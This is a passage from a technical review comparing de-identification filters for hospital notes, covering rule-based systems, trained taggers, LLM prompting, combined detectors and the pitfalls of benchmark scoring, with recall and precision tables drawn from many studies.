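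On hospital notes, Privacy Filter missed most of the identifiers. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* reports that, without fine-tuning, its recall was 32.9% on nursing notes and 28.8% on the refilled discharge summaries. Different definitions probably explain some of this too, since Safe Harbor covers almost every date connected with a patient, while Privacy Filter is meant to mark only dates that identify a private person. But they can't explain all of it, because Privacy Filter found only 8,359 identifiers in the discharge summaries. Even if all of them had been among the 12,632 names without a clue, it would still have missed a third of those names.

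In OpenAI's own tests, Privacy Filter relied heavily on nearby words to recognize phone numbers. In short English sentences, it found 92% of them when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the number, 57% when the phrase came after, and 32% when there was no phrase. Recall for names fell less, from 99% to 89%.

The model can also miss sensitive text when the clue that identifies it is too far away. In another test, the writer said early in a conversation that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. Recall fell as the distance grew. De Bourcy and colleagues think the training data contained too few examples of this kind. Each of the model's eight layers can carry information across at most 128 tokens in either direction, so a clue more than about 1,000 tokens away can't affect the label.

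Unusual formats caused further misses. Recall was 67% when the writer spelled out digits and 63% when the detail contained extra spaces. Writing "[dot]" in an email or web address made little difference, with recall of 98%.

Privacy Filter also removes some harmless text. In an example OpenAI published with the model, it masks the date of a product launch, which doesn't identify a private person. In computer code, it found 96.5% of the passwords and other secrets, but about a quarter of what it marked as secret was harmless.

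### Whose details do taggers miss?

A filter's average performance can hide large differences between groups of people. Xiao and colleagues (2023) tested how well filters recognise patients' names and found significant differences by gender and race in most of them, according to Zambare and colleagues. Rule-based filters are particularly poor at recognising uncommon names, which Moore and colleagues note are found in underrepresented groups.

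Privacy Filter's recall depends on the language of the text. On its main benchmark, recall ranged only from 93.7% in Dutch to 96.9% in French. De Bourcy and colleagues also tested it on synthetic text in 13 other languages, where recall ranged from 80.1% in Hausa to 93.1% in Portuguese. The gap between languages was wider in short sentences that named the kind of detail just before giving it, with recall of 95.6% in English but between 71.5% and 82.1% in the 11 other languages.

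Differences also appear when the notes are all in English. Zambare and colleagues trained taggers on US discharge summaries with typical American identifiers. They then put in names, addresses, phone numbers and other details typical of speakers of other languages. Recall for the BERT tagger had been 99% with American details, but it fell sharply with the new ones. The researchers also trained versions on a mixture of backgrounds, each time leaving out the one they were about to test:

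| Background of the identifiers | Recall after training on American identifiers | Recall after training on a mixture without this background |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 80% | 99.3% |
| Spanish | 77% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 80% | 99.7% |
| French | 83% | 99.3% |
| Bengali | 75% | 99.5% |

The taggers trained only on American details still did well with British, Australian and Canadian ones. Zambare and colleagues found that recall for men's and women's names differed by less than five percentage points in almost all models, a more reassuring result than the one from 2023.

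The last column of the table suggests that a tagger can learn to handle unfamiliar kinds of names if its training notes include several naming traditions. But all the substitute details came from one software library, which has few for some languages. Real patients' names and addresses probably vary more.

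## Do large language models make better filters?

A large language model (LLM) can filter notes without annotated training examples. The developer describes in ordinary words what to remove, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model applies the description to each note.

### Rewriting the note or listing the identifiers

The simplest method is to ask the model to return the whole note with the identifiers masked. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues told each model to replace identifiers with labels and leave the rest of the text unchanged, so that "Shelby Smith is a 3yo F" would become "[NAME] is a 3yo F".

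This method's weakness is that the model writes the entire note again, and nothing forces the copy to match the original. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-7b-IT, a small Google model, to anonymise hospital reports. It added a made-up injury from "one month back", recommended treatment and translated text into other languages. Two other small models sometimes added explanations of what they had done, or long runs of punctuation. The researchers found no invented text from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, though they read only 50 outputs for each version of the instructions.

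The alternative is to ask the model only for a list of the identifiers and leave the removal to ordinary code. For the lighthouse keeper's note, the list might begin:

- Margaret Oduya (name)
- 12 March 2024 (date)
- 4471902 (record number)

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* describes a careful version of this. The program cuts each note into overlapping chunks of 2,000 characters and restricts the model's answer to a list of texts and their types. It then searches the note for each listed text and ignores any it can't find. The filtered note contains only original text and labels, so nothing the model invents or misspells, such as "Margaret Oduyo", can get into it.

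Listing can still leave identifiers behind. In that example the real name would stay in the note, because the code had nothing to match it with. The code may also remove too much, since it replaces listed text wherever it occurs. If the model lists "76" as an age, an oxygen reading of 76 will disappear too. *RedactOR* (Singh, Dzialo and colleagues, 2025), a system from Oracle, avoids this by prompting the model to include some neighbouring words, such as "76 years old", so that the code can find the right place.

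Singh and colleagues also showed how much depends on the way a developer uses the model. They ran GPT-4o with their own method and with prompts from two other teams on 100 notes from the 2014 i2b2 corpus, and compared the results with two commercial services trained for the task:

| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first team's short prompt | 65.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o, first team's detailed prompt | 82.7% | 61.8% |
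| GPT-4o, second team's prompt | 67.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o in RedactOR | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Amazon's service | 94.3% | 95.5% |
| John Snow Labs' service | 98.7% | 94.8% |

RedactOR's lead over the other prompts may be partly due to the scoring, which required a filter to mark the right place in the note. RedactOR also goes over each chunk twice. Still, the John Snow Labs service missed fewer identifiers than RedactOR, and it caught every identifier in 90 of the 100 notes, compared with 79 for RedactOR.

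### Eight models on children's cancer notes

Palacios and colleagues ran a larger comparison at Texas Children's Hospital, using 100 notes about children with cancer in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers, mostly dates and names. They tested eight LLMs against two purpose-built systems. One was Stanford's TiDE, which combines a trained name recogniser with patterns, and the other was OpenMed PII, a trained tagger. They also tested patterns alone and patterns with spaCy, a general-purpose program that recognises names in text.

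These are the results for the four other filters and four of the LLMs, which had instructions covering the 18 Safe Harbor categories:

| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | about 88% |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Patterns and spaCy | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| Stanford TiDE | 75.9% | about 80% |
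| Patterns alone | 57.4% | 96.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1, at 92.0%. It missed 211 identifiers, about a sixth as many as TiDE. The difference was especially large for phone numbers. TiDE found 47.9% of them, while the four LLMs with the best F1 averaged about 97%, because staff write pager codes and internal extensions in formats that patterns don't cover. But TiDE found every medical record number, and no LLM removed all the marked identifiers from more than 65% of the notes.

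TiDE normally also searches for each patient's known details, as the London filter CRIS does. Palacios and colleagues turned this feature off so that every filter had the same information. In a second test, on 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, TiDE had the highest recall of any system, at 97.6%. Giving it the patients' details made almost no difference. The best LLM scored only slightly higher on F1, at 89.4% to TiDE's 86.6%.

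Those 49 notes came from a collection built for TiDE, which may have given TiDE an advantage. They also contained mostly standard identifiers, with little of the local shorthand found in the cancer notes. The LLMs probably led by so much in the first test because the cancer notes contained many unusual identifiers, so a hospital with more conventional notes should expect a smaller gain.

The precision figures, including Sonnet's 88.3%, also don't measure how faithfully the models copied the rest of each note. Because the LLMs rewrote the notes, the researchers counted an identifier as removed if it no longer appeared in the output, and counted a false alarm only when a label appeared where it shouldn't. A model that changed a drug dose without inserting a label would lose no points.

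### What better instructions changed

Of Sonnet's 211 misses, 61 were identifiers that only someone familiar with the hospital would recognise. They included 38 abbreviated names of institutions, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, and 15 names of buildings or facilities. Palacios and colleagues added instructions to remove institution names and abbreviations, named buildings, pager numbers, and staff names next to their qualifications. Sonnet then caught 48 of the 61.

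It also began to remove more harmless text. The researchers responded with a list of things to keep: clock times, test results, drug doses, ages under 90, words for family relationships and clinical abbreviations. They gave a wrong and a right example of each. The table shows Sonnet's average over five runs with each set of instructions:

| Instructions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor categories | 95.8% | 88.1% |
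| With the hospital's own identifiers added | 97.5% | 80.7% |
| With the list of things to keep added as well | 96.9% | 82.9% |

The final instructions caught more identifiers than the original ones but had lower precision. Some of the apparent false alarms were real identifiers that the annotators had missed, so the loss of precision was smaller than measured. The gains may also be overstated, because the researchers wrote the new instructions after studying Sonnet's mistakes on the same notes.

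Models that had removed too much at first benefited more from revised instructions. Between the first and final versions, precision rose from 61.3% to 81.6% for Kimi K2.5 and from 19.8% to 92.4% for GPT-oss-120B. But naming the hospital's own identifiers in the instructions reduced MiniMax M2.5's recall by 14 points. A hospital that switches models should therefore test its instructions again, even if they worked well with the previous model.

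### The Oxford comparison

Kuo and colleagues tested filters on 3,650 radiology and pathology records from Oxford hospitals. Two clinicians marked each record. Only 17,496 of the 479,760 words (3.65%) were identifying.

| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A single clinician | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft's Azure de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4 | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| AnonCAT, a tagger fine-tuned on 365 of the records | 85.0% | 97.8% |
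| GPT-3.5 | 80.7% | 85.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 90.4% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-7b-IT | 90.5% | 2.1% |

Microsoft's Azure service, built for this task, had the best F1 of the automatic filters. Microsoft supplied it free and funded the computing, but had no say in the study. Llama-3-8B had higher recall than the clinician, but about 12 of every 13 words it removed were harmless. The researchers saw it delete diagnoses and symptoms.

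GPT-4 was also less consistent than the Azure service. Its F1 was 94.9% on general pathology reports, which follow a template, but 67.2% on bone and joint X-ray reports, which are less structured and mention fractures named after people. GPT-3.5's F1 rose from 53.0% with no examples in the prompt to 83.1% with ten.

The Oxford results are weak evidence about patients' names, because only 31 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to patients or their relatives. They are also a poor guide to current LLMs, since Kuo and colleagues ran the tests between April and June 2024. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, a 2026 test on nursing notes, Gemma 4 found 95.6% of identifiers with 87.6% precision, while the RoBERTa-based detector found 87% with only 58.3% precision. Gemma 4 was larger than the old Gemma and listed identifiers instead of rewriting the notes,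 and the developer had used these notes to choose the settings. Still, a model that a hospital can run on one graphics card can now do much better than the small models in the Oxford tests.

### Why studies disagree about taggers and LLMs

Published results for the same LLM vary widely. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, surveyed studies in which GPT-4's recall ranged from 75% to 97%, with different notes and prompts. They then compared Llama 3.3, a large open model, with ClinicalBERT, a trained tagger, on two sets of notes:

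| Notes | Llama 3.3 recall | Llama 3.3 precision | ClinicalBERT recall | ClinicalBERT precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 Canadian referral letters | 99% | 75% | 93% | 20% |
| 2,000 US discharge summaries | 94% | 73% | 95% | 89% |

Llama did much better than ClinicalBERT on the letters and somewhat worse on the summaries. The researchers had refined Llama's prompt on a tenth of the letters, while ClinicalBERT's developers had pretrained it on the collection that the summaries came from. Each model outperformed the other on the kind of notes it had been prepared for, so neither result shows which would do better in a new hospital.

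LLMs may also do better on messy text. In *Guardians of the data*, a study of medical records in Brazilian Portuguese, a trained tagger had the highest F1 on synthetic notes, but GPT-4o did best on real ones. The researchers think GPT-4o handled the irregular writing in real records better.

### Using a large model to train a small one

A hospital can also use an LLM to label training notes, train a small tagger to reproduce those labels, and then use the tagger for everyday filtering. In this method, known as distillation, the LLM is the "teacher" and the tagger is the "student".

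In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to label notes at Stanford and trained a smaller model on the results. They first built a test set of 1,381 varied notes containing 10,229 identifiers, and asked four LLMs to list the identifiers in each note. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, each with an average recall of 90% across nine kinds of identifier. The researchers chose Flash because it was cheaper to run, and had it annotate about 13,000 other notes. They used these to train DeBERTa v3, a tagger with 184 million parameters that runs on an ordinary workstation.

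| Kind of identifier | Teacher's recall | Student's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 98% | 94% |
| Healthcare workers' names | 96% | 90% |
| Names of patients and others | 95% | 88% |
| Phone numbers | 95% | 85% |
| Hospitals and other organisations | 88% | 79% |
| Locations | 66% | 55% |
| Average of all nine kinds | 90% | 81% |

The student did worse than its teacher in every category and missed more than twice as many patients' names. Scores for locations were low partly because a filter had to cover at least 80% of an address to get credit. Counted token by token, recall for locations was 90% for the teacher and 87% for the student. The LLMs' scores may also be slightly too high, because the human annotators started from identifiers that an LLM had already marked.

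Distillation didn't solve the problem of using a model on another hospital's notes. On the 2014 i2b2 notes, the student model found 79% of patients' names but only 39% of hospital names. Like other taggers, it needs retraining if the hospital's rules on what to remove change.

### Cost, privacy and reliability

In the 49-note test, Sonnet cost just under one cent per note and Opus about four cents. At those rates, a million notes would cost about $8,700 with Sonnet or $44,000 with Opus. Sonnet took 4.6 minutes to process the 49 notes, while TiDE took 27 seconds. A delay of several seconds per note would matter more in an output filter, where a user is waiting for the reply, than in a research archive.

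Filtering a very large archive could cost much more. Posada and colleagues estimated that running Gemini 2.5 Flash on all of Stanford's clinical text, about 158 billion tokens, would cost $694,000 at the cheapest rate available in March 2025. Nearly all of that was for output, because they assumed the lists of identifiers would contain more than three times as many tokens as the notes. That ratio seems too high for their prompt, since the test notes have about one identifier for every 39 tokens and listing an identifier would usually take fewer than 39 tokens. The true cost might be a fraction of their estimate, but a local tagger would still be much cheaper.

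Privacy is a more basic objection, because a cloud model must receive the unfiltered notes. Hospital policies and data agreements often forbid this. Palacios and colleagues used Amazon's cloud under a contract that barred Amazon from keeping the notes or training on them. A hospital can also run an open model on site. The largest Gemma 4 model in the 2026 nursing-note tests took about 0.4 seconds per note on a workstation with one graphics card.

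The choice of local model matters a lot. With help from patterns and name lists, the smallest Gemma 4 model in those tests found 88.6% of identifiers and the largest found 96.8%. When both had instructions without examples, Ministral 3 matched the largest Gemma's recall, but its precision was 12.9%, compared with 76.9% for Gemma.

An LLM may also give slightly different results when it processes the same note again, although Sonnet's F1 hardly changed over five runs. A more serious failure was that GPT-oss-20B sometimes used so many tokens on reasoning that it ran out before it finished the note. A cloud provider can also update a model without changing its name, so a filter may behave differently from the version a hospital tested. A hospital that keeps its own copy of an open model avoids that risk.

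### When is an LLM the better choice?

An LLM makes the most sense when notes are full of local shorthand and the hospital has no annotated examples to train a tagger on. It also makes sense when the rules on what to remove change often. The hospital still needs some annotated notes for testing, because neither a model's general ability nor its results elsewhere reliably predict how well it will do on the hospital's own notes.

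For large numbers of fairly uniform records, a trained tagger or a specialist commercial service is usually the better choice. It costs less to run, and in the Oxford and i2b2 comparisons the best commercial service also found more identifiers than the LLMs with usable precision. If a hospital uses an LLM, it should normally ask for a list of identifiers instead of a rewritten note. The model can miss a name either way, but it can't add a false diagnosis to the record if it only returns a list.

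## Is a combination of filters better than one?

A combination of filters usually finds more identifiers than the best single filter in it, but the gain is smaller than it would be if the filters' mistakes were independent. The combination also tends to remove more harmless text. Combining filters is appealing because rules, trained taggers and language models have different weaknesses. How much a hospital gains depends on how often the filters make the same mistakes and on what the system does when they disagree.

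### Ways to combine detectors

Suppose three detectors read the lighthouse keeper's note and mark these items (the results are invented):

| | Rules | Trained tagger | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Oduya | | marked | marked |
| 555-0148 | marked | | marked |
| Cobb Harbor | | | marked |
| Parkinson (the disease) | marked | | |

The simplest policy is to remove whatever any detector marks, which is the union of their results. Here the union removes all three identifiers, but it also removes "Parkinson". A majority vote removes only what at least two detectors mark, which keeps "Parkinson" but also leaves "Cobb Harbor" in the note.

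A developer can also send each category to the detector that handles it best. If the rules handle numbers, the tagger handles people's names and the language model handles places, the system gets all four items right. Another option is to let the language model veto anything that only the rules marked, which restores "Parkinson". In stacking, another small model learns from annotated notes which detector to use in each situation.

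Some filters that look like a single method are already combinations. For example, Norgeot and colleagues added a statistical program to Philter's rules to improve precision.

### How the Veterans Health Administration came to combine tools

Ferrández, South and colleagues (2012) made an early argument for combining filters in *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents*. They ran five existing tools on 225 US Veterans Health Administration notes containing 5,416 identifiers. They left the three rule-based tools unchanged and trained the two taggers on the 2006 i2b2 notes.

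| Tool | Type | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeDS | Rules | 78% | 45% |
| HMS Scrubber | Rules | 65% | 32% |
| deid | Rules | 64% | 81% |
| HIDE | Trained tagger | 49% | 89% |
| MIST | Trained tagger | 46% | 95% |

These figures count an identifier as found even if the tool marked only one character of it. When the tool had to cover the whole identifier, recall was never above 36%.

The best tool also varied by category. MeDS found 99% of patients' names, while each tagger found only about half. After being retrained on the veterans' notes, the taggers found 93% and 94% of dates, more than any rule-based tool, but still only 51% of patients' names. All five tools did badly on the names of health care units. The annotators had defined that category broadly, counting abbreviations such as "ENT" (ear, nose and throat), which many hospitals would leave in.

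Ferrández and colleagues concluded that rules should first catch as much as possible and a trained model should then discard the false alarms. The project built a system this way, called BoB ("best of breed"). In *Can Physicians Recognize Their Own Patients in De-identified Notes?*, a later test by Meystre, Shen and colleagues, ward physicians read 86 discharge summaries that BoB had processed and did not correctly recognise any of the patients.

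Combined systems also took the top three places in the 2014 i2b2 task, according to *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*. The most successful approach used rules for some categories and trained taggers for others. The paper criticizes developers for assigning the categories mainly by intuition, and tests stacking instead, in which a classifier received the results of a rule-based program and two taggers and decided which marks to accept.

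The stacked system had a higher F1 on the 2014 notes than the better tagger alone, at 96.8% compared with 96.3%. Its precision was also higher, but its recall was slightly lower, at 95.4% compared with 95.7%. The classifier evidently rejected some correct marks along with the false alarms. A hospital mainly worried about leaks would therefore have done slightly better with the single tagger.

### How many misses does a second detector catch?

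A union can't have lower recall than its best member, and there is a simple formula for how much higher it might be. Call the two detectors' recalls r1 and r2. The first misses a share 1 − r1 of the identifiers. If the second is no more likely to miss those than any others, it misses a share 1 − r2 of them. Both detectors then miss (1 − r1)(1 − r2) of all identifiers, so:

Recall of the union = 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)

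*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, by the independent researcher Valentin Burkin, provides a test of the formula. On 844 identifiers in nursing notes, a tagger trained on hospital notes had 87.0% recall and a language model had 95.6%. By the formula, the two together should have reached 99.4% (1 − 0.13 × 0.044), but they reached 98.7%.

Even a gap this small means that more than twice as many identifiers were left in the notes. The language model missed 37 identifiers. If the tagger had found 87% of those, about five would have remained, but it found only 26, leaving 11. It caught 19 of the 23 places that the language model had missed but only seven of the other 14 items, because some identifiers are hard for both filters.

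Detectors that resemble each other gain much less. Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined two taggers that had learned from the same annotated notes. One relied on clues and word lists that people had written, and the other was a neural network that worked out its own clues. The table compares both studies with the formula:

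| Notes | First detector's recall | Second detector's recall | Union, by the formula | Union, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes (tagger and language model) | 87.0% | 95.6% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| i2b2 2014 (two taggers) | 96.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| Boston discharge summaries (two taggers) | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.99% | 99.4% |

On the i2b2 notes, the older type of tagger caught only about one in six of the words that the neural network missed. One was "Christmas", which counted as a date and was on a word list but never appeared in the training notes. The neural network was better at misspellings, such as "in teh late 60s". Both taggers were likely to fail where the training notes had no useful example and no list helped.

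To estimate the leakage from two products used together, a hospital should run both on the same annotated notes and count the identifiers that both miss, rather than multiply their miss rates. It will probably gain more from a second detector of a different kind than from a slightly better one of the same kind.

### The cost in false alarms

A union of filters includes the false alarms of every filter in it. In Burkin's test, the language model's precision was 87.6% alone and 57.1% with the tagger added. The system went from removing one harmless item for every seven real identifiers to removing three for every four. Assuming each correct mark covered one identifier, adding the tagger caught 26 more identifiers but produced about 500 more false alarms.

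Using different detectors for different categories recovered much of this loss. Because the tagger was most useful for places, Burkin tried keeping only its marks for places and organisations. Recall was 97.9% and precision 74.7%.

Some additional filters barely helped. When Burkin added a list of names and places from the US Census to the language model and patterns, the combination found only two or three more identifiers, and precision fell from 71.7% to 51.7%. Patterns for dates and numbers didn't measurably increase the number of identifiers found beyond what the language model caught, but Burkin kept them because they behave the same way every time.

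Voting seems to offer a way around the problem. Imagine three detectors that each find 90% of sensitive words and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones, and whose mistakes are unrelated. In a set of notes with 1,000 sensitive words and 39,000 harmless ones, they would do this:

| Policy | Sensitive words removed | Harmless words removed |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 900 | 390 |
| Remove what any of the three marks | 999 | 1,158 |
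| Remove what at least two mark | 972 | 12 |
| Remove what all three mark | 729 | 0 |

If detectors made mistakes independently, requiring two votes out of three would produce both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single detector. Real detectors share some mistakes, so the gain is smaller, but voting can still help. *De-identifying Australian Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2021) compared 12 combinations of trained models, and a word-by-word majority vote among all six models performed best, ahead of the stacked versions.

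Requiring more votes can raise precision slightly but greatly reduce recall. *A Concept Annotation System for Clinical Records* (2010) used voting to find medical concepts rather than identifiers. Requiring five votes gave 95% precision and 53% recall. Requiring six raised precision to 98% but cut recall to 20%, which in a privacy filter would leave most identifiers in place.

### Can a model check the results?

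Instead of counting votes, a developer can ask a language model to look at each marked item in context and reject the false alarms. Burkin tested this with the same language model that had searched the notes, and told it to keep an item marked if it was unsure. The results depended on whose marks it was checking:

| Marks the model could reject | Recall before and after | Precision before and after |
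|---|---|---|
| The tagger's, in every category | 99.1% → 97.9% | 50.8% → 69.5% |
| The tagger's, except places and organisations | 99.1% → 98.8% | 50.8% → 62.7% |
| Its own | 95.7% → 71.1% | 84.2% → 87.5% |

When the model checked its own marks, it rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers it had just found, and precision rose by only 3.3 points. Checking the tagger's marks worked much better, though the model rejected real names of hospitals and wards until Burkin barred it from judging places and organisations. With that restriction, the check lost two of 844 identifiers and raised precision by almost 12 points. The model was also allowed to reject only marks that no other detector supported.

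Palacios and colleagues tried a wider range of checks in their study at Texas Children's Hospital. They compared 14 arrangements of several model calls with a single call that used their best instructions. They tested these on ten notes containing 1,758 identifiers, which they had re-annotated more thoroughly. None of the 14 improved on the single call's average F1 of 90.7%.

In one arrangement, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to remove as much as possible and then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to restore anything harmless. F1 ranged from 89.0% to 94.2% over five runs, because Opus restored far more in some runs than in others. The best run scored well above the single call, but the other four scored below it. The researchers found no way to get the high score consistently.

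Running this two-model arrangement three times and taking a majority vote didn't help, because the runs tended to remove the same harmless items. A vote among three different models, Sonnet, DeepSeek and Kimi, had the highest recall of any arrangement, at 98.6% compared with 98.1% for Sonnet alone, but precision fell from 84.4% to 83.2%. The voting and self-correction schemes needed between 1.7 and 6 times as many model calls as the single prompt.

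Palacios and colleagues argue that a second pass rarely helps because the note already contains everything the model needs. If the instructions don't say that "TCH" identifies a hospital, rereading the note won't supply that fact. They think Oracle's RedactOR system may be an exception because, unlike their own models, which read each note whole, it processes notes in chunks, so its second pass can find things the first missed.

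The researchers' conclusion is fair if F1 is the measure, but the three-model vote left about nine fewer identifiers in these notes than Sonnet did. A hospital that planned to publish its notes might prefer the vote for that reason. The evidence is thin either way, because the researchers chose the ten notes on which the models and the original annotators disagreed most.

### The final test of the layered filter

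After the development tests, Burkin fixed several versions of the filter and ran them on the other half of the nursing notes and on the refilled discharge summaries, which contained 29,023 identifiers.

| Filter | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, tagger and patterns | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
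| The same, with the restricted check | 98.2% | 70.5% | 94.9% | 96.7% |
| Language model and patterns | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Tagger, patterns and name lists | 88.3% | 43.0% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| deid with its local lists | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford and Penn tagger | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |

The full combination missed 10 identifiers in the nursing notes, compared with 31 for the language model and patterns. The version without a language model did worse there than deid alone, so combining detectors doesn't guarantee a good filter. The full combination beat deid on these notes by 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 3.3, so chance could explain the difference. However, deid had the advantage of lists made for those notes.

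The full combination removed only 0.57% of the harmless text in the nursing notes, despite its low precision there. Most of these notes contain no identifiers or only one or two, so a few false alarms make up a large share of all marks. On the discharge summaries, which average almost 60 identifiers each, the combination removed slightly more of the harmless text, 0.78%, but had 95.9% precision.

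These results come from one person, Burkin, who built the tool, chose its settings and ran the tests. An AI coding assistant wrote the software and drafted the paper under Burkin's direction. Burkin committed to four predictions before the final run, and all four held, but earlier results on the same notes were already known. The competing tools ran untuned, and the Stanford and Penn tagger ran without the rule-based component its developers recommend. Both sets of notes came from the same Boston hospital. The code and results are public, so other researchers with access to the notes can repeat the tests.

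### What if one detector stops working?

A combined filter has more parts that can break. If the language model crashes and the program treats the missing output as "nothing found", it releases the note after removing only what the other detectors marked. In Burkin's development test, this would have lowered recall from the combination's 98.7% to the tagger's 87.0%, with no error visible in the output.

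Burkin's tool therefore stops and returns nothing if any detector fails. If the language model's answer is cut off, the program splits the text in half and tries again, and it stops if the answer still doesn't fit. Stopping when a detector fails is a sensible rule for any filter that relies on several detectors, though it will delay some notes. The rule doesn't help when a detector runs normally but misses a name.

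Another safeguard is to test the filter before each session. Morpheus, a de-identification program for Greek hospital notes, processes a fixed test note whenever it starts (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, *Morpheus*, 2026). If the output differs from the expected result, perhaps because someone updated a software component, the program holds every document for human review. The design also includes a further check at the exit.

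### A separate check at the exit

Morpheus combines rules, word lists and trained taggers, and replaces what they find with surrogates. A separate program then scans the finished text for anything that looks like a phone number, address, email address, postcode or hospital number. If it finds one that Morpheus didn't insert, it flags the note for a person to review.

The researchers tested this on 500 synthetic Greek discharge notes written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and checked by two clinicians. Morpheus removed 7,666 of 7,937 identifiers, or 96.6%. The exit check flagged two of the 271 that remained.

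The exit check could not recognise most of the others. Of the 271, 199 concerned institutions, mainly the hospital's name or address in the letterhead, and hospital names have no fixed format. Only seven of the leftovers were of types the exit check was designed to find. It caught two telephone numbers but missed three street addresses and two postcodes that lacked the usual surrounding words. The street addresses followed a label that was missing from a rule the exit check shared with the main program, so both missed them.

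The exit check was still of some use. Only three of the leftovers were complete details linked to a patient: two relatives' phone numbers and a companion's surname. The check caught both phone numbers. But the test can't show how well the check would work on real notes, and the researchers didn't measure how much the human review would add.

Rorris and colleagues deliberately gave the exit check no list of hospitals. They argue that if it had used the main program's list, it would have missed the same names the main program did. That is a good reason not to reuse the list, but the exit check still missed the names without it. It needed a different source of information about hospitals.

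The hospital's records could be that source for patients' own details. Burkin's tool includes an exit check that blocks any text still containing a name, date or number from the patient's record. The test notes came without such records, so Burkin could not measure how many leaks the check would stop.

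## How far can benchmark scores be trusted?

A benchmark score can show which of two filters did better on a particular set of notes, but it is weak evidence of how much either would leak in a hospital. The score depends on how researchers count matches, who marked the correct answers and where the notes came from. Changing any one of these can move the same filter's recall by more than ten points.

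### One output, four scores

The note about the lighthouse keeper contains eight identifiers, which come to 12 words. Suppose a filter removes six of them completely. It also removes "Margaret" but leaves "Oduya", and removes "Cobb" but leaves "Harbor". Its recall depends on what the researcher counts:

| What counts as found | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier with any part removed (any overlap) | 8 of 8 | 100% |
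| A word | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| An identifier removed completely (whole span) | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| A note with no identifiers left | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The 100% is too high, because the patient's surname is still in the note. But whole-span scoring can give a score that is too low. If the annotators marked "Dr Feld" and the filter removed only "Feld", the name would count as missed even though nothing leaked. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a de-identification program, avoids exact matching for this reason. Its two test sets often differed on where an identifier starts and ends, so an exact score would have partly measured those differences.

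The method of counting can change a score substantially. When de Bourcy and colleagues tested OpenAI's Privacy Filter on passwords and other secrets in computer code, its F1 was 84.2% counted by token and 61.7% counted by exact span.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin counted an identifier as found if a detector flagged any part of it. By that rule, Philter found 99.4% of identifiers in the refilled discharge summaries, compared with 95.3% for Burkin's full combination of detectors. Measured by characters, however, the combination removed 97.1% of the identifying text and Philter only 83.3%, because Philter often left part of an identifier in place.

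Recall can also overstate protection when a note repeats a name. If a note mentions Ruth four times and the filter removes three of those mentions, recall is 75%, but anyone can still read her name. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) describes a stricter measure, entity recall, which counts a person or detail as protected only if the filter masks every mention.

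An overall score can also hide failures on rarer kinds of identifier. In the children's cancer notes that Palacios and colleagues used for *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, 72% of the marked identifiers were dates. A filter that removed every date and nothing else would have 72% recall on those notes but leave in every patient's name.

### Why 98% accuracy can mean a bad filter

Because identifiers are so rare, even a filter that misses many of them can be highly accurate.

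In Aghakasiri and colleagues' tests on US discharge summaries, a modified version of Presidio, Microsoft's open-source filter, was 98% accurate but had only 75% recall, leaving 34,674 sensitive words in the text. ClinicalBERT's accuracy was only one percentage point higher, at 99%, but it left 7,137 sensitive words, about a fifth as many.

Two of the eight language model studies that Aghakasiri and colleagues compared reported only accuracy. One of them reported 99% accuracy for GPT-4, but that figure is a poor measure of how many identifiers the model missed.

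### When the gold standard is wrong

Human annotators miss identifiers too. If a filter catches one that the annotators missed, researchers count it as a false alarm, and if the filter also misses it, researchers don't count the miss.

Palacios and colleagues noticed the first problem because their language models kept removing details that the annotators had left unmarked. In the 100 notes, they found 414 of these details that looked like real identifiers, including hospital abbreviations, building names and operating room codes. A clinical expert checked 49 of them in context and confirmed that all 49 were identifiers.

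The team then took the ten notes where the models and annotators disagreed most and marked the confirmed terms wherever they appeared. This added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions based on the Safe Harbor list, had 97.2% recall on these notes when measured against the original labels and 84.7% against the new ones.

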